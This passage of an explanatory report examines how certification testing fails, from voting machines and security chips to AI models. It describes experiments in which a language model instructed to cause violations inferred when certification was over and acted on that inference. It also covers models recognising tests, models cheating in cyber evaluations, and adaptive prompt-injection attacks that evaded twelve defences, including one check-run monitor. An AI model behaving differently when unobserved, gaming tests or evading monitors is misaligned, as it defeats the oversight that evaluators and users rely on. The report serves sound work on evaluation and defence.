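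A stricter test can also require far more trials than are available. In a second robot task, the reference failure rate was 45%. Singh calculates how many trials an evaluator would need to certify a system at this rate at least 95% of the time, while certifying one with a higher rate at most 0.625% of the time. The evaluator would need an average of at least 56 trials if the higher rate is 65%, about 5,700 if it is 47%, and about 22,900 if it is 46%. The last figure is 574 times the 40 trials available. Halving the difference that the test must detect roughly quadruples the number of trials needed.

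Those trials would give a much more precise estimate of how the system behaves during testing, which matters for accidents. But an evaluator who ran all 22,900 would still be exposed to an attacker who waited until testing was over.

### Singh's experiments

Singh tested whether attackers could do this in practice. In the first robot task, a program that began interfering after certification caused failures in 34 of the 36 trials that followed. In the second task, a similar program caused failures in 14 of 31. The certification test was lenient. It only had to rule out a failure rate of 88%, so three trials without a failure were enough for a certificate in the first task.

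A more convincing experiment used AgentDojo, a simulated environment in which an AI agent handles banking tasks. Singh ran 48 assessments, all of which ended in certification. After each one, Singh ran the next four tasks twice, once with an attacker interfering and once without. There were 96 security violations in 192 tasks with interference and none in 191 without. One other task without interference timed out, and Singh counted it against the result. Interference therefore added an average of 1.98 violations per four tasks (95% interval 1.67 to 2.29). Both runs continued from the same assessment, so the difference must be due to the interference or to chance, and chance is very unlikely.

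Keeping the date of approval secret may not stop such an attacker. In another experiment, Singh gave a language model the goal of causing violations but, instead of telling it when the certificate was issued, gave it only hints that were right 80% of the time. The model's average estimate of the chance that certification was over was 7% during the assessment and 74% afterwards. When the hints were no more accurate than chance, the estimates were 14% and 49%.

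Violations after certification rose from 1.41 per eight tasks with coin flips to 2.07 with the real hints. This part of the evidence is weaker because some runs had no clear outcome. If all of those runs had gone against Singh's conclusion, the estimated increase would fall from 0.67 to 0.28, and the 95% interval would include zero.

Singh is the paper's only author and ran every experiment in simulation. The preprint doesn't include the code or detailed records, so nobody else can yet check the experimental results properly. The bound is better supported because any reader can follow its proof. Its relevance to a real system depends on its assumptions, especially about whether an attacker keeps access after approval and whether anyone still monitors the system.

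### Monitoring and revocation

One of the assumptions no longer holds if the evaluator keeps monitoring the system after approval and can withdraw the certificate. Singh analyses a monitor that raises a score after each failed use and lowers it after each successful one. If the score reaches a set threshold, the system stops permanently.

The threshold limits false alarms. Let *α* be the largest acceptable chance that the monitor stops a system whose failure rate is no higher than *p*. For at least eight uses, the number of failures above the rate *p* can then never exceed

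√(½*H*(ln(*H*/*α*) + (1 − *p*)/(4*p*))) + 1.

This limit holds whatever the attacker does, even if he knows the rule and can see the score. With 40 uses, *p* = 0.225 and *α* = 0.05, the limit is about 13 extra failures, compared with the 26 an attacker could expect to cause without a monitor. The monitor's advantage grows with the number of uses. Over 10,000 uses, the limit is about 257 extra failures, compared with more than 6,400 expected without a monitor.

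Singh also tried the monitor on the simulated banking agent, in 48 runs of 24 tasks each, against an attacker who could see the score. Average violations per run fell 68%, from 12.00 to 3.81. The monitor stopped 45 of the 48 runs and raised no false alarms in another 48 runs without an attack.

But the average number of completed tasks also fell, from 24.00 to 12.21, and a system that has stopped cannot commit violations. Without the monitor, there was one violation for every two tasks. At that rate, 12.21 tasks would have produced about 6.1 violations, so the drop in completed tasks accounts for roughly 5.9 of the 8.2 violations avoided. The rest may have been avoided because the attacker held back to keep the score down.

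Stopping an AI agent is reasonable if it is moving money to the wrong accounts. It is a worse option if people depend on the system, because an attacker who wants only to disrupt it can cause a few failures and trigger the monitor to shut it down. An election office that stopped all its scanners at noon would prevent further miscounting but would need another way to count the votes. Revocation therefore works best where there is a fallback, such as hand-counting paper ballots.

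Monitoring also requires knowing whether each use succeeded, and a paperless voting machine keeps no trustworthy record of that. Exhaust instruments in the boot of a car are better, since the engine's software cannot alter their readings. Even then, monitoring allows a response only after a failure, which may be too late if the first failure does irreversible harm.

### Evaluation awareness in AI models

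An AI model may also be able to tell a test from ordinary use, without any outside attacker. Recognizing a test in this way is called evaluation awareness. Developers discuss it in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. One way to measure it is to count how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test.

Counting how often a model says it suspects a test can mislead in both directions. The model may recognise a test without mentioning it, which makes the count too low, or it may voice the same suspicion about real requests. If it suspects a test in 20% of its tests and in 20% of its real conversations, its suspicions do not help it tell the two apart. Singh's experiment used coin flips as a baseline for a similar comparison. They showed how far the model's estimate would rise with time alone, so Singh could attribute the remaining difference to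 the hints.

A model that recognises a test may still behave exactly as it would anywhere else, so two findings in the literature that Singh reviews are compatible. A 2025 paper by Needham and colleagues reports in its title that language models "often know when they are being evaluated", and Knecht and colleagues concluded in 2026 that evaluation awareness has only a limited effect on behaviour.

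Models can also behave differently once they detect a change in their situation. In Singh's experiment with hints, the language model interfered in 84% of its decisions when it judged that certification was probably over and in 8% when it did not. Singh had told this model to cause violations, so the result shows that a model with a harmful goal can act on what it infers about its situation, but not that other models would.

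To find out whether recognising a test changes a particular model's behaviour, evaluators can give it the same tasks with and without signs that it is being tested, assigning the two versions at random. Comparing the tests in which the model voiced suspicion with the rest is not enough, because the tests that raised suspicion may also have been harder or more contrived.

Without comparing how a model behaves when it does and does not recognise a test, it is hard to judge how much evidence a pass provides. Suppose a model gets through 1,000 tests without a failure but recognises 900 of them. If recognition makes no difference to its behaviour, all 1,000 count, and the upper limit on its failure rate is about 0.3%. If the model always behaves safely when it recognises a test, only the other 100 count, and the limit is about 3%. Even 3% may be too low, because the tests it did not recognise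 may not resemble the situations in which it would do harm.

The 900 recognised tests would still show that the model can behave safely. Similarly, the Volkswagens' FTP-75 results proved that the cars had equipment capable of meeting the limit, but the regulators wanted to know whether that equipment would be working on the road.

A failed test is harder to dismiss than a passed one, but it can also be difficult to interpret if the model detects the test. A model that treats a scenario as fictional may do something in it that it would not do to real people. Evaluators who see this have found a fault in either the model or the test, and they need to work out which before they count the result for or against approval.

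## What unscripted attack testing adds to certification

American voting systems must now undergo a penetration test before certification, and schemes for certifying security chips have included attack testing for much longer. Attack teams find flaws that scripted tests miss, but some products that passed attack testing have turned out to be weak.

### How an attack team works

An attack team usually starts by reading the system's manuals, design documents and, if they can get it, source code, and by looking up how similar products have failed. They then form hypotheses about possible flaws, such as "the machine accepts whatever is on the card", and test the most promising ones first. When a hypothesis is right, they look for other places where the designers might have made the same mistake. Security researchers call this the flaw hypothesis method.

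*How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) describes a flaw well suited to unscripted attack testing. It was in the IBM 4758, a tamper-resistant device that banks use to store cryptographic keys. Its software was supposed to prevent any single employee from learning the most sensitive keys, which were 112 bits long and consisted of two 56-bit halves. Nobody can try all 2^112 possible keys, but trying all 2^56 possible values of one half was already feasible.

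Someone studying the design might wonder whether the device checked that the two halves of a long key belonged together. It did not, so an attacker could find each half separately and get the device to accept them as one long key. Finding both halves took at most 2 × 2^56 = 2^57 tries instead of 2^112, and in 2001 it took two days. The attacker could then read the bank's other keys.

The attack used only functions available to the device's ordinary users. A scripted test that tried each function in turn could easily have missed it, as with the combined attacks on voting machines. A team that found this flaw would next check whether the device failed to link any other data that belonged together, and whether competing products had the same weakness.

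### When the testers stop

Testers with a script finish when they have run the last case, and a reader can look up exactly what they tried. An attack team has no fixed list of cases, so it stops when it runs out of time or money. If the team finds nothing, the reader needs to know what it tried, how skilled it was, how long it worked and what access it had.

A simple model shows how much the length of the test matters. Suppose a product has ten flaws, and a team would need an average of 50 working days to find any particular one. Suppose also that the team is equally likely to find it on any day, and that finding one flaw does not help with the others. The chance of finding a given flaw in a five-day test is

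1 − e^(−5/50), or about 9.5%.

The team will find about one of the ten flaws on average. If the manufacturer fixes it, about nine remain. An equally skilled attacker who also has five days then has about a 59% chance of finding at least one of them, and one with 50 days is almost certain to. The testers would need 200 days to have a 98% chance of finding any given flaw.

Real teams do not find flaws at a steady rate. They may find the easy ones first, or speed up as they learn the system, as the Pennsylvania State University team did in Ohio. Still, as the model shows, a successful five-day test is poor evidence that the manufacturer has now fixed everything, because the defenders have to find all ten flaws and an attacker needs only one.

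### Experiments on exploratory testing

Researchers have compared scripted testing with exploratory testing in controlled experiments, though without attackers. Itkonen and Mäntylä (*Are Test Cases Needed?*, 2013) repeated an experiment that Itkonen and colleagues published in 2007. Afzal, Ghazi and colleagues (*An experiment on the effectiveness and efficiency of exploratory testing*, 2014) ran a third version. All three experiments used the same text editor, jEdit, to which the researchers had added faults.

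| Experiment | Testers | Average hours per tester, exploratory / scripted | Average defects per tester, exploratory / scripted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itkonen and colleagues, 2007 | 79 students | 1.5 / 8.5 | 7.04 / 6.37 |
| Itkonen and Mäntylä | 51 students | 4.6 / 19.5 | 5.47 / 6.06 |
| Afzal and colleagues | 46 students, 24 professionals | 1.5 / 1.5 | 8.34 / 1.83 |

In the first two experiments, every student used both methods, on different features of the editor. The number of defects hardly differed, and neither difference was statistically significant. The large difference was in effort, because the students spent most of their scripted hours writing the test cases. In the 2013 experiment, they found 1.49 defects an hour by exploring and 0.33 with scripts. (They reported their own hours, and 48 of the 51 did the scripted test first, so they may have had some practice by the time they explored.)

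Afzal and colleagues assigned 35 people to each method and gave everyone 90 minutes, including the time needed to write any test cases. The explorers found 292 defects and the scripted testers found 64. But 90 minutes was very little time for the scripted group, since the students in 2007 had needed about seven hours to write their cases. The experiment is therefore better evidence about hurried testing than about certification, where a laboratory can spend months on its scripts and use them again on the next product.

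The exploratory testers found 30 defects that appear only when a tester combines three or more inputs or conditions, about 10% of their total. The scripted testers found two, about 3% of theirs. This is the result most relevant to security, because many attacks also depend on unusual combinations. But the comparison of percentages is shaky because the scripted group found so few defects of any kind.

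None of the three experiments measured how well people find ways to attack a system. The testers compared the editor with its user's guide, whereas an attacker looks for behaviour that no guide mentions. The testers also tried to find as many defects as possible. By that measure, a method that finds eight harmless defects is better than one that finds a single way to steal every key in a bank, even though the second is more useful to an attacker.

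The experiments weaken one argument for scripts, which is that writing test cases beforehand helps testers find more faults. The main benefit of scripts to a certification body is that others can repeat, compare and audit the tests.

The experiments also suggest that using several testers helps. In 2013 the average student found five or six defects by exploring, but the 51 students together found 40 different ones, partly because each student explored only half of the features. Afzal and colleagues also cite a review of earlier experiments that recommended combining different testers over combining different techniques. If the same holds for attacks, two independent teams with five days each may find more than one team with ten days.

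### Penetration tests of American voting systems

The federal requirement for penetration tests grew out of a change in laboratory accreditation. In 2021 the EAC asked NVLAP, NIST's accreditation programme, to add penetration testing to the skills it requires of laboratories. The laboratories gained accreditation under the new rules in November and December 2022. Since then, the EAC has required penetration tests for systems submitted under VVSG 1.0 as well as 2.0. Systems it certified earlier may never have had one.

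Congress's version of the requirement is section 6805 of the defence authorisation act. *Bipartisan Election Security Provision Co-authored by Senator Collins Signed into Law*, from Senator Susan Collins's office, traces it to the SECURE IT Act, a bill she and Senator Mark Warner had introduced. The U.S. Code's *Certification and testing of voting systems* gives the enactment date as 18 December 2025. The EAC had 180 days to comply, until 16 June 2026. In a memo dated 15 June, it told election officials that its existing policy met the requirement.

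Section 6805 does not specify a minimum length for the test, what kind of attacker the testers should imitate, or which findings should stop the EAC from certifying a system. Both a brief test by a team without the source code and a year's work by a team with full access could satisfy the text.

The law requires the commissioners to vote on who may carry out the tests, based on competence. That became difficult in July 2026, when the commission lost its last members. Reuters' *White House scrutinized election agency over 2020 vote before firing its leaders* reports that all four seats were then empty and that the Senate must confirm any replacements.

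Manufacturers and the accredited laboratories manage the tests, so the conflict of interest that Wagner and Norden described in 2007 applies to penetration testing too. It may be harder to detect there, because the EAC can spot a case missing from a script by comparing the test plan with the standard, but it has no list of required attacks with which to check an attack team's effort. The EAC's executive director has asked Congress for money to set up an independent security testing programme, according to Democracy Docket's *Despite battles over voting, comity reigns at meeting of federal elections panel*. This seems sensible, especially if the programme chooses and pays the testers itself.

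Certification also covers only the voting system, while an attacker can choose a different target. The Election Assistance Commission (EAC, 2026) has been working with MITRE on a separate penetration exercise for the systems that report results on election night. McLaughlin (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts are using AI to help secure election infrastructure*, reports that the security company XBOW found a flaw in one of the EAC's own web applications that could have given an attacker almost full control of a server. The server had no connection to voting machines or voter rolls, but an intruder might have used it to get further into the agency's network. XBOW helped the EAC fix the flaw before the November 2026 election.

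### Five days in Los Angeles

California runs its own attack tests, including one on Los Angeles County's VSAP 4.0, the system whose functional tests left the result of voting twice unclear. According to the California Secretary of State's *Los Angeles County Voting Solutions for All People (VSAP 4.0) Staff Report* (2026), the laboratory SLI Compliance carried out the security testing on 1–5 December 2025. It apparently also checked the system against the state's security and telecommunications requirements during those five days, which would have left less than a week for open-ended attacks.

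In *Security and Telecommunications Test Report*, Nestico (2026) acknowledges that unscripted attack testing "cannot verify the security" of a system. The testers set priorities partly by the time and resources available, and gave the most attention to attacks that could change the outcome of an election. They had no prior knowledge of the source code.

The threat model has four kinds of attacker: a voter, a poll worker, an election official and an employee of the vendor. The testers should assume that attackers may be well funded, may have had access to the system during its development, and may work together. Under the rules, however, an attack scenario must not conflict with the manufacturer's procedures for using the system. A team that took this literally would ignore attacks that begin when an official violates those procedures. California's 2007 red teams, by contrast, were told to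 assume nothing about procedural safeguards.

The team reported no open problems with the device voters use to mark their ballots. It found critical, medium and low-priority vulnerabilities in the network that manages those devices. The critical and medium ones were fixed immediately, and the team confirmed the fixes. Without the test, the county might have used the system with critical vulnerabilities in it.

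The management network also still used expired security certificates (files that let computers verify one another's identity), and some of the infrastructure lacked current security patches. The parts of the system that count and lay out ballots still had medium and low-priority vulnerabilities, mostly in their encryption. Nestico considers the risk of anyone exploiting these "virtually non-existent", because the network has no outside connection and the county keeps the equipment in a guarded place.

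That judgement is reasonable if the attacker is a stranger on the internet. It is less convincing for the insiders in the laboratory's own threat model, and Nestico acknowledges that a vendor's employee or an election official could reach the vulnerabilities. SLI also had a policy of not demonstrating whether anyone could exploit the weaknesses it found, so the low rating is not based on failed attempts to exploit them.

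Nestico's account does not make clear whether the system resisted many clever attacks or faced only a few. The remaining findings came largely from Nessus, a scanner that checks computers against a database of known weaknesses. Running a scanner is useful, but it is close to running a script. Nestico lists two other tools, including a 2019 version of the Kali Linux toolkit, but does not describe any hypothesis that the team tested and rejected during the open-ended phase.

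The summary is also more favourable than the findings. The review of the county's documents found no description of the physical and procedural controls for handling and counting ballots at the central location. It also found that the county had not labelled every software file as the standard requires. Yet Nestico concludes that "all aspects of the documentation" were satisfactory. The missing description of controls matters more than the labelling, because the low risk ratings depend on the county protecting its equipment well.

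The Secretary of State's staff listed both gaps as unresolved but concluded that the system met the law, including the requirement that it be safe from fraud or manipulation, citing its isolated network, seals and locks. The county promised to supply the missing documents and to install the patches and new certificates in its next release. It could not install them immediately because approval applies to a frozen version of the software. To keep running exactly what the laboratory tested, a county may therefore have to leave known weaknesses in place.

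### How Common Criteria rates attackers

Manufacturers can have chips, firewalls and many other products certified under Common Criteria, an international standard for security evaluation. A commercial laboratory evaluates the product, and a government body issues the certificate. The evaluation includes attack testing, and the scheme specifies more explicitly than section 6805 how strong an attacker the product must resist.

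Evaluators rate each possible attack by assigning points for the time, expertise, special equipment, knowledge of the product and access to it that an attacker would need. The total determines the "attack potential", which ranges from basic to high. A product that is claimed to resist attackers with moderate potential must withstand attacks rated moderate or lower. At the lowest level, evaluators mainly search public sources for known weaknesses and try them. At higher levels, they also analyse the design and code for new weaknesses.

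Rating attacks by the effort they require gives the certificate a clearer meaning. An attack that requires several experts, a year and a purpose-built laboratory does not contradict a certificate that covers only basic attackers. But evaluators can rate only the attacks they think of, and an attack can become easier. An expert might need months to develop an attack that an amateur could then repeat in an hour with a published tool. For smart cards, evaluators therefore score the effort of developing an attack separately from the effort of repeating it.

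### Why certified products failed

When someone breaks a certified product, the evaluators may have missed the flaw for several reasons. It may have been outside the scope of the evaluation, the evaluators may not have worked hard enough, they may have had an incentive to overlook it, or nobody may have known about that kind of attack yet. Each reason would call for a different remedy.

The IBM 4758's certification fell short because the evaluation was too narrow. The device held the highest level of certification under FIPS 140, an American standard for cryptographic equipment, and had tamper-detecting mesh, temperature sensors and X-ray detectors. The evaluators examined the hardware and its core software, but not the additional software that enforced the rules about keys. Murdoch and colleagues point out that the banks cared about those rules. More days spent attacking the casing would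 not have tested whether the software enforced them securely.

Incentives better explain why evaluation missed a weakness in the Ingenico i3300, a terminal on which shoppers enter their PINs. The Common Criteria requirements for such terminals specifically mention resistance to devices that record PINs, so the attack was within their scope. Researchers still found it easy to add such a device to the i3300, which had a compartment where it could be hidden. The attack did not depend on new knowledge, because criminals were carrying out similar ones before the researchers published theirs.

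When Murdoch and colleagues investigated how the terminal had passed, they couldn't find out which laboratory had evaluated it and were refused a copy of the report. A licensed laboratory had done the work, but no government body had certified the result. APACS, which represented British banks, ran the scheme and called its approved terminals "Common Criteria evaluated" instead of "certified". Because outsiders didn't know which laboratory was responsible, the laboratory had little reason to fear losing its licence over poor work.

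Evaluation laboratories may have little reason to fear losing their licences, even in the proper scheme. In 2012 Murdoch and colleagues knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence, and stricter laboratories complained that they were losing business. The American scheme that preceded Common Criteria avoided this problem because the National Security Agency evaluated products itself. The agency was also protecting its own government's secrets, so it would suffer if it missed a flaw.

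In the payments industry, the customer often suffers instead. Banks have asked courts to accept certification as evidence that a disputed payment must be the customer's fault, often without disclosing the certification report. The customer's expert then cannot find out whether the evaluators tested for the attack in question.

Two further cases involve certified chips from the German manufacturer Infineon. In 2017 Matúš Nemec and colleagues, mostly at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, published the ROCA attack, which exploited a pattern that Infineon's software left in the cryptographic keys it generated. For several common key lengths, an attacker who had only the public half of a key could work out the secret half with a practical amount of computation. Estonia had to suspend the certificates on many of its national identity cards.

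This failure had little to do with later advances in knowledge, because the main mathematical technique was about two decades old. Finding the pattern also did not require access to Infineon's secrets. Members of the same group had earlier compared large numbers of keys from different sources, and Infineon's stood out. An evaluator could have done the same. Insufficient effort therefore seems the most likely explanation, although the software's secrecy also meant that fewer outsiders could check it.

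In 2024 Thomas Roche of the security company NinjaLab described EUCLEAK, a flaw in another part of Infineon's cryptographic software. One step in producing a digital signature took slightly longer for some secret values than for others. Someone with the device and the right laboratory equipment could measure the difference in timing through the device's electromagnetic emissions and recover the key. Roche demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey, a small device used to log in to accounts.

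The flaw had survived more than a decade and dozens of evaluations at a high level. Evaluators of such chips routinely look for this kind of leak, so neither the scope of the tests nor knowledge gained since then is a good explanation for why they missed it. If each laboratory relies on earlier results for a component that has already passed, dozens of certificates may depend on only a few close examinations.

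Individual failures cannot show how well certification works overall, because researchers don't write papers about chips that remain secure. For the sec-certs project, also based at Masaryk University, Adam Janovsky and colleagues built software that reads thousands of certification documents, matches the products with a public database of vulnerabilities, and traces which certified products rely on others. When someone finds a flaw in a chip, the software helps people identify the cards and passports that contain that chip.

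The project also found that some security requirements are associated with fewer and less severe known vulnerabilities. This is encouraging for certification, but it doesn't prove that the requirements caused the difference. Manufacturers that accept strict requirements may be more careful anyway. The number of known vulnerabilities also depends on how many people look for them, and far more researchers can examine a popular firewall than a smart card whose maker keeps its design secret.

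### When knowledge changes

Even an honest, thorough evaluation can become outdated. Willis Ware's 1970 report on protecting classified computers, a forerunner of today's schemes, recommended that experts certify the design, then certify each installation, including its procedures and staff, and recertify as circumstances required. FIPS 140 and Common Criteria certify only the design. Murdoch and colleagues suggest that evaluators also re-examine a payment terminal when criminals become more capable, since its certificate may otherwise remain valid until the product has left the market.

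Attack tools that use AI make this more urgent. Federico Kirschbaum of XBOW told McLaughlin that his team uses them to find vulnerabilities that people had been unable to find. He has a commercial interest in saying so, and McLaughlin notes that attackers could not exploit every bug that AI finds. But if such tools reduce the expertise or time that an attack requires, they lower the attack's rating on the Common Criteria scale. A product could then fall short of its certified level even if it hasn't changed.

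### Estimating the flaws that remain

A certification body can hire two attack teams and compare their results to get a rough estimate of how many flaws both missed. Suppose the first team finds 20 flaws, the second finds 15, and five appear on both lists. The second team found a quarter of the first team's flaws. If it also found a quarter of all the flaws, there are 60 in total. The teams found 30 different flaws between them, so another 30 would remain.

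Ecologists count fish the same way, by marking some and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. The method assumes that the teams work independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. In practice, both teams tend to find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate of total flaws too low.

Marcel Böhme applies another idea from ecology to fuzzing, in which a program feeds a system huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. An ecologist who keeps finding species that have appeared only once in the survey should expect to find more new ones. Similarly, suppose a fuzzer has tried *n* inputs and seen *f* kinds of behaviour exactly once. The chance that the next input will produce a new kind of behaviour is then about

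*f*/*n*.

For example, if 200 kinds of behaviour have appeared exactly once in a million inputs, the chance that the next input reveals a new kind is about one in 5,000. A fuzzer that tries 1,000 inputs a second would then find something new about every five seconds, so it is worth continuing. If only ten have appeared exactly once after a billion inputs, the chance is one in 100 million, and the next discovery would take about 28 hours on average, which is a better reason to stop than running out of money.

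Most new behaviour is harmless. But if every input that reveals a new bug also produces new behaviour, the next input is at most as likely to reveal a new bug as it is to produce new behaviour. Böhme calls the chance of discovering a bug by continuing to test the "residual risk".

The formula assumes that the fuzzer keeps drawing inputs in the same way. Many modern fuzzers instead keep inputs that reach new code and make small changes to them, which can make a particular bug easier to find as the run continues. Böhme and two co-authors showed in 2021 that the simple estimates can then be far too low, and proposed corrections.

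Even a perfectly corrected estimate describes only what the same fuzzer would find next. An attacker may search differently, for instance by reading the code. In the earlier example of a program that fails for one four-byte number, a fuzzer could stop triggering new behaviour long before it tried that number.

A fuzzer also detects only the failures its operators set it to detect, most often crashes. It could have run on the IBM 4758 for years without reporting the flaw in the key rules, because an attacker could obtain the bank's keys without crashing the device.

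## Fixed attack tests of AI models and attackers who adapt

Many safety tests of AI models use a fixed attack set, a list of known attacks that testers choose in advance and run unchanged against each model. An adaptive attacker studies the system, notices which attempts fail and changes method. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used adaptive attacks against twelve defences, most of which had stopped nearly every attack in their designers' own tests. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

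### How a test script for an AI model runs

The tests cover two main kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model do something its developer has forbidden, such as explain how to build a weapon. In a prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. Someone else plants an instruction in material the model will read, such as an email or a web page, and hopes the model will follow it.

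A script for jailbreaks starts with a list of harmful requests, often in wordings that worked on earlier models. HarmBench is one public list. A script for prompt injections needs an environment with messages, files and tools. AgentDojo, the environment in which Singh tested the simulated banking agent, has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 test cases with planted instructions, according to *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026). For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise an inbox in which one email contains an instruction to send private files to a stranger.

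The testers then fix the configuration, which includes the model version, the developer's standing instructions, the tools, and any filters that screen requests or answers. The script sends each item to the model and passes the response to a grader. For an agent, the grader can be a simple program that checks whether the agent sent the files anywhere. For a written answer, it is often another AI model that decides whether the answer breaks the rules. If the grader flags 5 of 500 answers, the attack success rate is 1%, and someone compares that figure with a limit set beforehand.

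### Why a pass is weaker evidence for a language model

Conventional programs also have far too many inputs to test individually, but testers can often sort them into groups. For example, a scanner that reads one neatly filled oval will almost certainly read another in the same place. Requests in ordinary language are much harder to group. There are 10^100 ways to choose twenty words in order from a vocabulary of 100,000, and two requests with the same meaning can get different answers. Levy and Perl cite research on small changes of syntax, which concluded that approval based on standard test sets would "falsely certify unsafe systems".

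Language models also usually choose their words partly at random. If a model refuses a request 99 times out of 100, a script that sends the request once has a 99% chance of recording a pass. Testers can turn the randomness off to make results repeatable, but customers may use the model with it on.

A model that refuses a request in the first message of a long conversation may agree to it in the thirtieth, after the user has responded to each of its objections. Someone who writes a test script beforehand does not know what the model will object to, and can only guess at the user's replies.

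Tools let more people give the model input. An agent that reads web pages and email takes some of its input from strangers, and its owner may never see what they wrote. Mistakes also matter more when the model can act, because a user can ignore a bad answer but may not be able to reverse a payment.

Developers may also train a model on public test items, either deliberately or by accident when they collect text from the web. The model may then handle those items well without handling similar ones any better. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a set of research priorities from a conference with participants from 11 countries, recommends keeping test materials secure and up to date so that developers cannot easily game them. This conflicts with NIST's 2007 plan to give every voting laboratory the same public tests, but ballot scanners do not learn from published tests as language models can.

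Finally, the system may change after approval. California's counties can use hashes to detect changes in their voting software, but people who use an AI model over the internet normally have no such check and may not know when the developer has adjusted a filter. The model may also treat users differently. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 model, so that it can refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. A test run from one kind of account may therefore not show how the model would respond to another.

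### When the grader is wrong

Suppose a model breaks the rules in a share *v* of its answers. The grader catches a share *s* of these violations and wrongly flags a share *f* of the harmless answers. The recorded violation rate is then

*sv* + *f*(1 − *v*).

If a grader catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, then among 1,000 answers with 20 real violations, it will flag about 16 violations and 10 harmless answers. The recorded total will be about 26 violations, which is 30% too high.

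Now suppose the developer improves the model until it makes only two violations in 1,000 answers. The same grader will flag about 12 answers, nearly all of them harmless. The model now makes a tenth as many violations, but the recorded rate has fallen by only a little more than half, because false alarms can make up most of the flagged answers when violations are rare.

A clean test record is weaker evidence of safety if the grader misses violations. By the 3/*n* rule, 300 random tests without a failure put the failure rate below about 1%. If the grader misses half of all violations, the same record only puts the true rate below about 2%.

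Grader errors can also distort a comparison between versions. Suppose the old and new versions each commit 50 violations, but the new one phrases its answers less directly, so the grader catches 90% of the old version's violations and only 60% of the new one's. The recorded count would fall from 45 to 30, even though the actual number is unchanged. Testers can find such errors by having people check a sample of the grader's decisions for each version, including answers the grader passed.

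Hand-checking a sample works less well against an attacker who finds wordings that fool the grader. Nasr and colleagues point out that graders are machine-learning models with the same weaknesses as the models they judge. Their attack program once raised its score by exploiting a quirk in the scoring, which showed nothing useful about the defence. They therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand.

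Tests of a model's abilities can go wrong in a similar way. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability. If a model gets the right answer by cheating, an automatic grader may credit it with a skill it lacks.

### Twelve published defences

The attacks that Nasr and colleagues used all follow the same loop. The attacker proposes some text, scores how well it worked, keeps the most promising attempts and uses them to write the next ones. Each failure therefore helps to guide the search, which doesn't happen with a fixed attack set. One automated attacker was a language model that had 32 sessions of five attempts on each test case and was trained between sessions, so that it got better at attacking the particular defence. Another kept a collection of its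 best attempts and asked a language model to improve on them.

For each defence, the researchers chose the methods they thought most likely to work. The percentages below are automated attack success rates.

| Defence | What it does | Result under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
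| RPO | Adds a protective instruction tuned against known attacks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to resist jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to resist prompt injections | Success in every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist prompt injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate filter | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate filter | 71% |
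| Data Sentinel | Checks incoming text with a secret task | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 95% |

On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, the success rate was as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and MetaSecAlign's designers had reported 2% against their defense. The comparison is especially clear for MetaSecAlign because Nasr and colleagues tested it in the same environment, where their adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time. They used only 80 of AgentDojo's cases, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the choice of cases is very unlikely to explain a difference of 94 percentage points.

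Several of the defences failed because their designers had built them around known attacks. This had happened before with image classifiers. In work that Talluri summarises, Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended classifiers in 2020 with a stronger set of attacks. All but one were less robust than their designers had reported, often by more than ten percentage points. That set of attacks then became a standard test, and a later attack outperformed it on 16 of 20 defended models. Talluri is an independent researcher relying on other people's experiments, but the pattern matches what Nasr and colleagues found for language models.

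MELON is a defense that runs an agent twice, once on the user's real task and once on a harmless substitute. If the agent takes the same action both times, the instruction behind it probably came from planted text rather than the user. An attacker who knew nothing about this check still succeeded 76% of the time when the agent ran on Llama 3.3 70B. With full knowledge of the design, the attack program raised its success rate to 95% by finding text that affected the real run but stayed inactive during the check. The defeat devices in Volkswagen's cars similarly changed how the cars ran during emissions tests.

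These results disprove any claim that the defences stop all attackers, but they do not show how many people could carry out the attacks. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and said they were not trying to measure how hard each defence was to defeat. Attackers facing filters could also see how confident the filter was that each text was malicious, which a criminal might not be able to do. The researchers tested each defence with its original procedure where they could, so the table does not reliably rank the defences.

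Their advice to defence designers is close to Herley's view of security claims. A test cannot prove that a defence is robust and can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken". Evaluators therefore need to try as hard as possible to break the defence, and the designers are often best placed to do so because they know where it is weakest.

### Human attackers

The study also included a contest in which more than 500 people attacked agents in AgentDojo for $20,000 in prizes. The 40 challenges used different combinations of model, defence and task. Contestants typed text for the agent to read, watched what the agent did, and tried again. Every challenge was beaten by at least one contestant.

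On a selected set of scenarios, AgentDojo's fixed attacks never succeeded, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, and the contestants collectively succeeded every time. The contestants' result reflects the best of hundreds of people, and an average contestant might well have done worse than the automated search. But a company that puts an agent on the internet also faces many people at once, and only one of them has to succeed.

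The contest produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON. The ratios between these counts don't measure how much stronger one defense is than another, because the counts depend on how many people tried each challenge and how long they kept going. The scoring also rewarded contestants for finding shorter versions of attacks that already worked.

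### The 2025 agent competition

A much larger competition ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 on a platform operated by the company Gray Swan AI, with AISI among the sponsors. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack agents built on 22 models, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The 44 scenarios gave each agent a job, simulated tools and a set of rules. In one, a participant talked a medical assistant into disclosing another patient's records.

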